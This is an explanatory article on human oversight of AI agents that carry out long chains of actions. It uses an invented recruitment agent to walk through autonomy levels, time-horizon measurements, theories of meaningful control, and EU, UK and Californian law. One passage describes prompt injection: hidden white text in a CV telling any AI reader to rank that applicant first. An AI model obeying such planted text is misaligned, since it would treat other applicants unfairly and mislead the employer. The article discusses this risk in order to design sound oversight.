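# Human oversight of AI agents that act over many steps with little human involvement

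## AI agents, action chains and the forms of human oversight

Human oversight of AI agents is the set of ways people direct, check, correct and stop them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools, with some independence from its user. A chatbot answers a question and then waits, while an agent may search the web, edit files, send emails, make payments and delete records before anybody looks at what it did. The action chain is the sequence of steps an agent takes from receiving the goal to finishing or stopping.

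A person can sometimes oversee a chatbot just by reading its answer before using it. This check may not be possible with an agent, because many of its actions take effect before a person hears of them. Laws and regulators still call for human oversight of AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, so organisations that build and use agents have to decide where in a chain of actions to involve a person and what that person can realistically do there.

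### How an agent works

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent as a compound software system in which one or more AI models act in an environment. The model is now usually a large language model, which produces only text, so other software has to turn that text into action. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this software the harness. It lists the available tools for the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results to it, handles passwords and memory, and contains the rule that ends the run.

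We use one invented example throughout. A company has 400 applications for one kind of job. A recruiter gives an agent the goal of ranking the applicants, inviting the best 40 to an interview, rejecting the other 360 and writing to everyone. The agent first drafts a plan. Then it makes a tool call, a single action that uses outside software, to open the first application in the company's database. The database returns the text of a CV, which is the agent's observation. The model uses this observation, the goal and the record of earlier steps to produce the next step, such as extracting the applicant's qualifications. This cycle of tool calls and observations repeats until the model treats the goal as reached or the harness stops the run.

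The agent can also divide the work. It might start ten sub-agents, give each 40 applications and collect the scores. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so the main agent is the user of the ten sub-agents. The recruiter is the user of only the main agent, and may never see what passed between it and the sub-agents.

Zhu and Cai call the loop "easy to draw and hard to validate". At each turn the model has to pick the right subgoal, fill in the tool's fields correctly, keep track of where it is and stop for the right reason. It also has to recognise incomplete or hostile observations. An applicant could hide white text in a CV telling any AI reader to rank this candidate first, which is usually called prompt injection. A stronger model may do better at all of these tasks, but it doesn't change the permission scope, meaning the tools,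 data, money and accounts that the agent is technically able to use. If the database account allows deletion, an agent can delete data however capable its model is.

Much of an agent's reliability comes from the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the engineering literature and concludes that many of the largest gains come without any change to the model. Its example is a coding agent that must add a feature to a large codebase, run the tests and submit the result. Without a harness, the project's structure, its conventions and the state of the work must all fit in one fragile prompt. Developers can instead use stored memory, written procedures and fixed formats for tool calls, and have the harness check outputs and handle failures. The harness also matters for oversight because developers can build in pauses there. Zhu and Cai count approval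 gates, monitoring and checkpoints among its ordinary components.

### Three forms of oversight, five roles for the user

Writers on oversight commonly distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. For example, a recruiter reads and approves each rejection letter before the agent sends it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can intervene. The agent sends the letters while the recruiter follows a dashboard with a stop button. With a human in command, people decide whether, where and within what limits to use the system, without following each run. A personnel director who allows the agent to screen applicants for warehouse jobs but not for management jobs is in command, even if she never sees a letter.

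A company can use all three at once, and the labels are too coarse to describe what a particular user does. Feng and colleagues offer a finer scale with five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, traces such scales back to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. Here are the five levels, applied to the recruitment agent.

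| The user's role | Division of work | With the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and drives; the agent helps on request | The recruiter reads the applications and asks for a summary now and then |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both work; the user can take over at any time | The recruiter edits the agent's plan and keeps the borderline cases for herself |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent asks how much a missing degree should count, then carries on |
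| 4. Approver | The agent turns to the user only for a green light in specified risky situations | The agent ranks everyone alone and waits before it sends rejections |
| 5. Observer | The agent has full autonomy; the user can monitor | The recruiter sees the letters in a log |

At the third level, the user is a consultant and has a different kind of control from a collaborator, who can take over the work and finish it. A consultant can pause the agent, comment and ask it to redo a step, but Feng and colleagues note that she may be unable to take control directly or edit the agent's output freely.

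Operators and collaborators are in the loop for most of what happens. An approver is in the loop for the actions listed as needing approval and, at best, on the loop for everything else. Observers are on the loop if they can stop the agent; otherwise they can only watch. None of these roles amounts to being in command, because they describe an agent's user in one piece of work, while command belongs to whoever decides whether the agent may run at all.

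Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent operates at a low level if its developers make it consult the user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and which depends heavily on the available tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unwatched has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has dozens of tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, adopts this distinction and concludes that evaluators should supplement capability tests by measuring how much user involvement an agent requests.

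Zhu and Cai are wary of ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy. They observe that people call a system "more agentic" when it has a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer-lived task or a more consequential environment, though none of these implies the others. They prefer to ask separately what the agent has authority to change, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions affect the real world. These dimensions are compatible with the five roles. The roles describe how much a person is involved, while the dimensions help determine how much involvement the work needs. An observer is enough for an agent that sorts copies of files in a sandbox, but much less clearly enough for one that writes to 360 disappointed people in the company's name.

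### How long agents can work alone

The best-known measure of how much agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks, which METR also pays skilled people to complete. For each AI model, METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success on a task to the time the task takes a human expert. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

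On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. The Decoder, in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026), reported a result of at least 16 hours. METR posted a warning with the new entry: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The figure is therefore best read as a lower bound. The trend is steep in any case, as METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days when it enlarged its task suite in January.

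The 16-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR says explicitly that it does not mean agents can now work alone for 16 hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A success rate of 50% also does not justify leaving them unsupervised. Zhu and Cai make the same objection and add that the tasks are comparatively clean.

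Outside analysts have tested METR's time horizon estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between human testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

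METR published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Ranking job applicants looks more like work that calls for judgement than like fixing a program, because no automatic test can confirm that the right 40 people got an interview.

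Figures from inside AI companies show less capable agents than the chart does, though they also show rapid growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' rate of unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses such data to calculate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart at the same success rate. The OpenAI number includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Some of the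 gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an insider may be up to ten times faster. But a tenfold correction would not remove the discrepancy with current extrapolations of METR's trend, which Naam puts at 33-fold and 41-fold.

Companies are already using AI agents widely, although the question of their reliability remains unsettled. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports from OpenAI's figures that by mid-October more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. Agent working time had grown from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The latter is about 46 hours, more than a researcher could watch in a day.

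### Why a long chain differs from a single answer

Suppose that each step in a chain has a 99% chance of being right, regardless of whether the other steps are right. The chance that all steps in a 100-step chain are right is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each step instead has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance rises to about 90%. A user would hardly notice this difference in single answers, but over 100 steps it determines whether the chain usually works or usually fails.

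The same arithmetic shows that an agent with a long 50% horizon may be reliable only on much shorter tasks. If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of human-equivalent work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, close to the 4 hours that Naam reads off the chart, and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

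Independence is a strong assumption, however. Most encouragingly, it leaves out that agents can see the results of their actions and go back to correct errors. An agent that errs once in a hundred steps but corrects nine out of ten of its errors has an effective success rate of 0.999 per step, which raises its chance of completing a 100-step chain from 37% to 90%. But the agent needs a sign that something went wrong, and the error must be correctable. When a faulty program fails its test, the agent can try again, but no error message appears when an applicant is wrongly rejected. Sending a letter is an irreversible action, meaning that its effects cannot be undone without unreasonable effort or expense.

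Errors also tend to cluster. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its errors were independent, it would have had mixed results on more of them. In the recruitment case, an agent that misreads the job description may misjudge all 400 applicants in the same way. Clustering makes a flawless run more likely than the simple formula implies, but it also makes a bad run much worse.

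It also matters whether the steps form one chain. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could split them up. The recruitment job can mostly be split up in the same way. Suppose the agent takes five actions per application: it opens the file, extracts the qualifications, scores them, changes the applicant's status and sends a letter. An error on one applicant need not affect the next, except through the ranking, where an inflated score for one person pushes somebody else out of the top 40. The error rate per applicant therefore matters more than the chance of a perfect run, which at 0.99 per step is practically nil over 2,000 actions. Five steps at 0.99 all succeed 95% of the time. Without repair, that leaves about 20 of the 400 applicants with at least one error in their case, and at 0.999 about two. Zhu and Cai distinguish such affected people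 from the user because they neither chose the agent nor operate it, and hold that they need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

If a person spent two minutes checking each of the 2,000 actions, the review would take 67 hours, or more than eight working days. That is ten minutes per application, enough time for the recruiter to have read most of the CVs herself. The actions also differ in their consequences. Opening a file changes nothing for anybody, a score can be corrected until someone acts on it, and a rejection reaches a person who may not know that a machine was involved. Planning oversight therefore means deciding which actions need human involvement, and whether it should come before the run starts, at the moment of the action, while the agent works, or afterwards.

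## What counts as meaningful human involvement

A company can place a person at any of these points and still leave nobody in control. A recruiter who signs a list of 360 rejections without opening a file is involved in the process, and so is one who watches a dashboard with a broken stop button. Philosophers and lawyers have both tried to explain what is missing. The philosophers started with weapons that choose their own targets and the lawyers with decisions like credit scoring, but their answers overlap a good deal.

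### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it won wide agreement before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops such a theory from the philosophy of free will. It draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's argument that people are responsible for an action if the decision mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper treats an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and from this derives two necessary conditions for meaningful control, called tracking and tracing.

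A system satisfies tracking if it responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. Good results don't prove this, because the system would also have to behave correctly if the facts were different. For example, an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies got the pictures right by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

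The recruitment agent could fail in the same way. Suppose most past hires used the same CV template and the agent has come to favour it. The ranking may look sensible for this batch, but a qualified applicant with an unusual layout would score badly. The company can test for this before the run by changing one thing at a time in a sample CV. If the job needs a forklift licence, the score should fall when the licence is removed and stay the same when only the layout changes.

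Tracking doesn't settle whose reasons count. They may be the operator's, the designer's or the legislator's, and they may be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. The weapon still tracks his reasons, which is why he is culpable. By the same logic, an employer who tells an agent to mark down older applicants has meaningful control over it, so meaningful control doesn't guarantee that people are treated decently. People who disagree about which reasons are relevant will also disagree about whether a system tracks the relevant reasons. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account so that designers can apply it.

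Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. In hiring, the agent's developers may know that it reads unusual CVs badly but assume that recruiters check them, while the recruiters know they answer for the rejections but believe that the agent reads every CV well. The company then has nobody who both understands the agent's weakness and knows she is accountable for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders.

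The person who satisfies tracing need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to pilots, who should check before a flight whether the cockpit systems will let them do their duty, and to designers, who should make that check possible. A recruiter who agrees to oversee the agent has a similar reason to find out first whether she will have the time and access to do it.

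Writers on weapons disagree about whether control requires a person close to the action. Some insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think it is enough that commanders follow a proper targeting procedure before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group in principle, because they think morally relevant control is possible at a distance in space and time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander may be formally answerable for a system too complex for him to assess. Applied to agents, their view implies that a recruiter need not approve each step, as long as somebody understands the agent well enough before it starts and accepts its results as her own.

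### The overseer at step 50

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the overseer instead of the whole system. They consider the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

The recruiter watches the agent's fiftieth action, which extracts the qualifications from the seventeenth application. The agent has to score all the applicants before it can reject any, so it starts with three actions per file (open, extract, score). If it overlooks a forklift licence that the applicant mentions in a sentence about an earlier job, the rejection letter will not go out until more than a thousand steps later.

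Causal power means that the recruiter can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Watching alone doesn't give her that power, and neither do what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, which only seem to influence the system. If she corrects the licence field on her screen while the agent keeps using the copy in its memory, her correction is a pseudo-option. Stopping the whole run over one licence is a real option, though an unattractive one. She doesn't have to act at step 50 itself, because she can prevent a wrongful rejection at any time until the letter is sent. Sterz and colleagues suggest that for a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough if the overseer can override its output and report problems to the provider.

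Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. The recruiter can't tell from a log entry reading "licence: none found" whether the applicant has no licence or the agent missed it, so she needs the CV beside the entry. Sterz and colleagues point out that understanding a system's input can be as important as understanding its output, although Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, mentions only the output. This knowledge also gets harder to reach as a long run goes on. Anyone who compares two lines of text can see the mistake at step 50, but by the time the recruiter sees the ranking, it appears only as a low score at, say, rank 212.

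The recruiter has self-control if she can choose any of the options open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. The recruiter may well be alert at step 50, which is early in the run, but she could tire or get bored during the 383 extractions that remain.

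Sterz and colleagues count a worker's action as self-controlled even if she hits the stop button by reflex because a factory robot is about to injure somebody. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to set a stricter standard, since they deny meaningful control to a person whose only task is to push a button when a light goes on. The two cases differ in what the person knows, because only the factory worker sees the injury she is preventing. A recruiter who clicks "approve" whenever a box appears lacks that knowledge, like the person responding to the light.

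Fitting intentions, the least technical condition, require the overseer to want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues illustrate role conflict with an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates but is also supposed to prevent unfairness, which may only be possible by inviting people who look less suitable on paper. Accountability may make an overseer more careful, but if she must file a report each time she overrides the system, she may stop overriding it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, accepts that designers may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions, though satisfying work might make good intentions more likely.

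Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, a recruiter who couldn't see the CVs is not morally responsible for a wrongful rejection, even if her name is on the form. They warn against reading this as a legal rule. People seem to feel something similar. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. This is evidence about how overseers see their role, not about how many crashes a meaningful choice would prevent.

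Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave their definition vague about how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of overseer. They also leave open how effective oversight must be in a given setting. The four conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why an arrangement fails than for certifying that one is good enough. A company facing a regulator would want that certification.

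### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

The law on automated decisions has had to deal with this question because some of its protections apply only when a machine decides alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

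Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Real human involvement before the decision takes it outside Article 22, while intervention afterwards is a safeguard for a permitted automated decision.

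In its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, the European Commission has proposed to loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the article's general ban and make automated decisions easier. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the member states' first draft compromise dropped this change. A note from the Council of the EU shows that the member states were still negotiating the package's other GDPR amendments in April 2026.

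The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. The agency told her what her score was and how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only provided information and that its clients made the decisions.

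The Court rejected this division of labour. Its ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If a lender draws strongly on the score, producing the score is itself the automated decision. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges also warned that companies could get around Article 22 if the score were only a preparatory act. The German court had already pointed out that the agency would then owe the woman no explanation, because it hadn't decided anything, and that the bank couldn't give her one, because it didn't know how the agency had reached the score.

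Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody has invoked the right.

### The recruiter's signature

Under SCHUFA, the legal decision in a chain of actions can come before the last step. The lawyers Lölfing and Boardman read the ruling broadly in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. On this reading, the agent's ranking may be the decision even though a recruiter signs the list before any letter goes out.

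Suppose the recruiter looks over the ranking, moves two applicants into the top 40, drops two others and signs. She had the authority to change everything, but 396 of the 400 outcomes are the ones the agent proposed, which looks a lot like "almost all cases". The company would then need one of the exceptions, and it may struggle to show that automation was necessary for hiring when the recruiter could read the applications herself.

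She might do better by concentrating on the borderline. Reading the 30 applications on each side of the cut-off, ranks 11 to 70, would take ten hours at ten minutes each, and those decisions would probably be her own. But the ranking alone would still have rejected the 330 people at ranks 71 to 400, including the applicant with the overlooked licence at rank 212. Article 22 protects each of them individually, so her careful reading of the first group does nothing for them.

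Dropping the ranking doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the agent only extracts qualifications and the recruiter decides on every applicant from these extracts. If the licence is compulsory, she will reject almost everyone whose extract says "none found". The extraction at step 50 then has the same role as SCHUFA's score. The effect on the applicant is the same, but a court might treat the two cases differently, because SCHUFA concerned a prediction about a person's future behaviour and here the agent misread a fact.

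SCHUFA arguably doesn't apply to a single employer. The case involved two companies, and the Court reasoned in part that neither could be made to explain the score. An employer that runs its own agent can't claim that another company is responsible for the explanation. But the finding that the outcome almost always followed the score applies equally within one company. If the employer buys the ranking from an outside service, the case closely resembles SCHUFA, and the service itself may be making the decision.

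The recruiter could make the decisions her own by reading each CV and forming a view before she sees the agent's score. Sterz and colleagues mention this arrangement as a way to keep the system's output from influencing the overseer's judgement. It would use up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. Otherwise, the company can acknowledge that the ranking is the decision, find a lawful basis for it and offer applicants a real review afterwards. If the recruiter signs the list without reading the CVs, the company has neither an independent human decision nor the safeguards that an automated one requires.

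### The British and Californian tests

Under UK law, a decision is now solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* lists two further conditions for the rules to apply: a system must be making a decision about a person, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, proposes to read "decision" broadly, so an intermediate ranking could count.

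The consequences are milder in the UK than in the EU. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A British employer that provides the safeguards may therefore be able to let the agent reject applicants on its own. Stricter rules remain for special categories of data, such as health or trade union membership, which CVs sometimes reveal.

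In March 2026 the ICO opened a consultation on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to the lawyers' summary in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, employers can stay outside the rules only if a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. This is close to causal power, but adds a deadline. A recruiter who reads the rejection letters in a log the next morning has had no part in the decisions, though she may still be able to correct some of them.

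Many employers seem to fall short of this. In March, the ICO also reported on its dealings with more than 30 employers that use automated tools in recruitment. These employers often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* (2026). In May, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

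California's new law, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, covers firing and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, having vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. He called the earlier bill "overly broad" and said forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would cover some of the same ground (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). Unlike the vetoed bill, the new law does not cover hiring (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). It would therefore apply to an agent that picked employees to dismiss, but not to the recruitment agent.

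The statute, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If they rely primarily on one, they must direct a human to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other relevant information such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it either didn't rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. The statute doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts litigation over the word.

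Corroboration is a more concrete duty than "meaningful involvement" because it specifies what kind of material the reviewer should look at. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software flags an employee for chronic absence, but a reviewer opens the file and finds that the employee is on protected leave, so the flag can't be used. The statute weakens this duty by also letting the reviewer work from the data the system used. In the example, checking only the timecards would have confirmed the absences. Someone reviewing an agent's work has the same problem if she compares a score with the extracted qualifications and never opens the CV.

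The British and Californian tests deal mainly with the reviewer's power and knowledge, and much less with her attention or motives. Sterz and colleagues observe that fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the AI Act either. SCHUFA suggests an indirect way to assess both attention and motives, by measuring how often the outcome follows the machine's output. A bored reviewer and one who is afraid to override the agent will both agree with it nearly every time, but so will a careful reviewer of an accurate ranking. An agreement rate of 99% is therefore a reason to investigate which files the reviewer opened, how long she spent on them and whether she notices planted errors.

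## What the EU AI Act requires of an agent's overseers

The EU AI Act's oversight requirements start with the design of the system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies depending on how much a person really contributed to a decision. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk AI system and puts it on the market, to make effective human oversight possible. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, to assign suitable people to oversee it.

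Neither duty applies yet. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus package entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave companies more time to prepare, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Before the Omnibus, these rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

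### Which agents Article 14 covers

The Act doesn't define AI agents. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), this was a deliberate choice by legislators who wanted to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture. Agents fit the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machines that operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The Commission likewise explains in its FAQ *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* (quoted in Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act*) that agents are not a separate category and that the rules for AI systems apply to them.

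Article 14 binds only high-risk systems, however, and an agent's risk class depends on its purpose, so a very autonomous agent can fall outside the article while one with little autonomy falls under it. Nannini and colleagues sort common agents by the rules that apply to them. An agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk. One that writes code, runs tests and deploys the result is mostly subject to transparency duties, and sometimes to duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. An accounting agent that triggers payments becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. A coding agent could therefore delete a company's customer records even though Article 14 had not required anyone to make it overseeable.

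General-purpose office agents are harder to classify. In May 2026 the Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. Under paragraph 12, an agent counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising shows the agent sorting CVs.

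An employer can also become a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) describes two ways this could happen in recruitment, by building an agent to sift CVs or by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. An employer whose own staff built the recruitment agent would have to assess the agent's conformity with the Act, write its technical documentation and register it in an EU database, as well as meet the deployer's duties.

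### Why a recruiter's approval doesn't change the classification

Under paragraph 70 of the European Commission's draft, a company can't avoid high-risk status by having a recruiter approve every rejection, because human involvement can't change the purpose of a system. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who can override it. The tool is high-risk because its scores are still a primary input to the decision.

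Human involvement can indirectly help a system qualify for an exemption. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system whose use appears in Annex III if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Under paragraph 71, the provider can cite the human role as evidence that the system's own task is limited in one of these ways, but can't obtain the exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A provider also can't exempt a system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as performance at work by automated means. An agent that scores applicants' suitability almost certainly profiles them.

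A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among small components. Suppose one sub-agent converts the CVs into plain text, another extracts the qualifications and a third scores them. The Commission accepts that converting file formats can be a preparatory task. But under paragraph 75, linked components that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, and the draft explicitly mentions agentic systems. The missed forklift licence at step 50 is therefore an error inside a high-risk system, even though extraction alone might have qualified for the exemption.

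The limits of this rule are unclear. Paragraph 76 allows the exemption for functions that are genuinely separable and don't materially influence individual cases. Paragraph 90, read literally, rules it out for any component of an agentic system, possibly even a calendar tool that books interview rooms. Paragraph 90 also cites paragraph 72, which is about something else, so the Commission may still revise the passage.

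An agent that only extracts qualifications is harder to classify. Tools that present facts without evaluating them may fall outside the high-risk category, but the draft counts tools that produce "competence profiles that condition shortlisting" as high-risk. By analogy with SCHUFA, an agent whose extracts in practice determine who is rejected would probably also be high-risk.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they will matter in practice, because the Commission wrote them partly for market surveillance authorities.

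### Article 14 applied to the recruitment agent

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it during the period of use. It isn't clear what this period is for an agent. If it is a single run, somebody must be able to see and influence the agent in the hours between the first CV and the last letter. If it is the months in which the company uses the agent, checks between batches of applicants might count too. The article's requirement of a stop button supports the single-run reading, because people can only interrupt a run while it is under way.

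Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruiter who checks only that the letters are polite wouldn't serve this aim, because the main danger to applicants is an unfair rejection. The requirement applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy. A provider would therefore have trouble defending an agent that misses one licence in ten by arguing that recruiters will catch the errors. Oversight must also address foreseeable misuse, such as a personnel department using an agent built for warehouse jobs to rank managers.

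The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could design the harness to hold every rejection until a recruiter releases it, which works even when the recruiter is in a hurry. Or it could direct the employer, in the instructions for use, to have someone read the CVs near the cut-off.

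Under paragraph 4, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The provider would have to tell the recruiter, for instance, that the agent tends to miss qualifications that applicants mention in running text. Nobody can follow 2,000 actions one by one, so the interface should also show patterns, such as a sudden rise in CVs in which the agent finds no licence. If ten sub-agents share the work, the recruiter needs to see these patterns for each one, because a fault in one sub-agent could spoil 40 applications and barely change the overall average.

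The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The article places particular emphasis on systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as when a recruiter signs off a ranking. This is a modest standard, because a provider could arguably meet it with a warning on the screen, and a recruiter who is aware of the bias can still approve every ranking.

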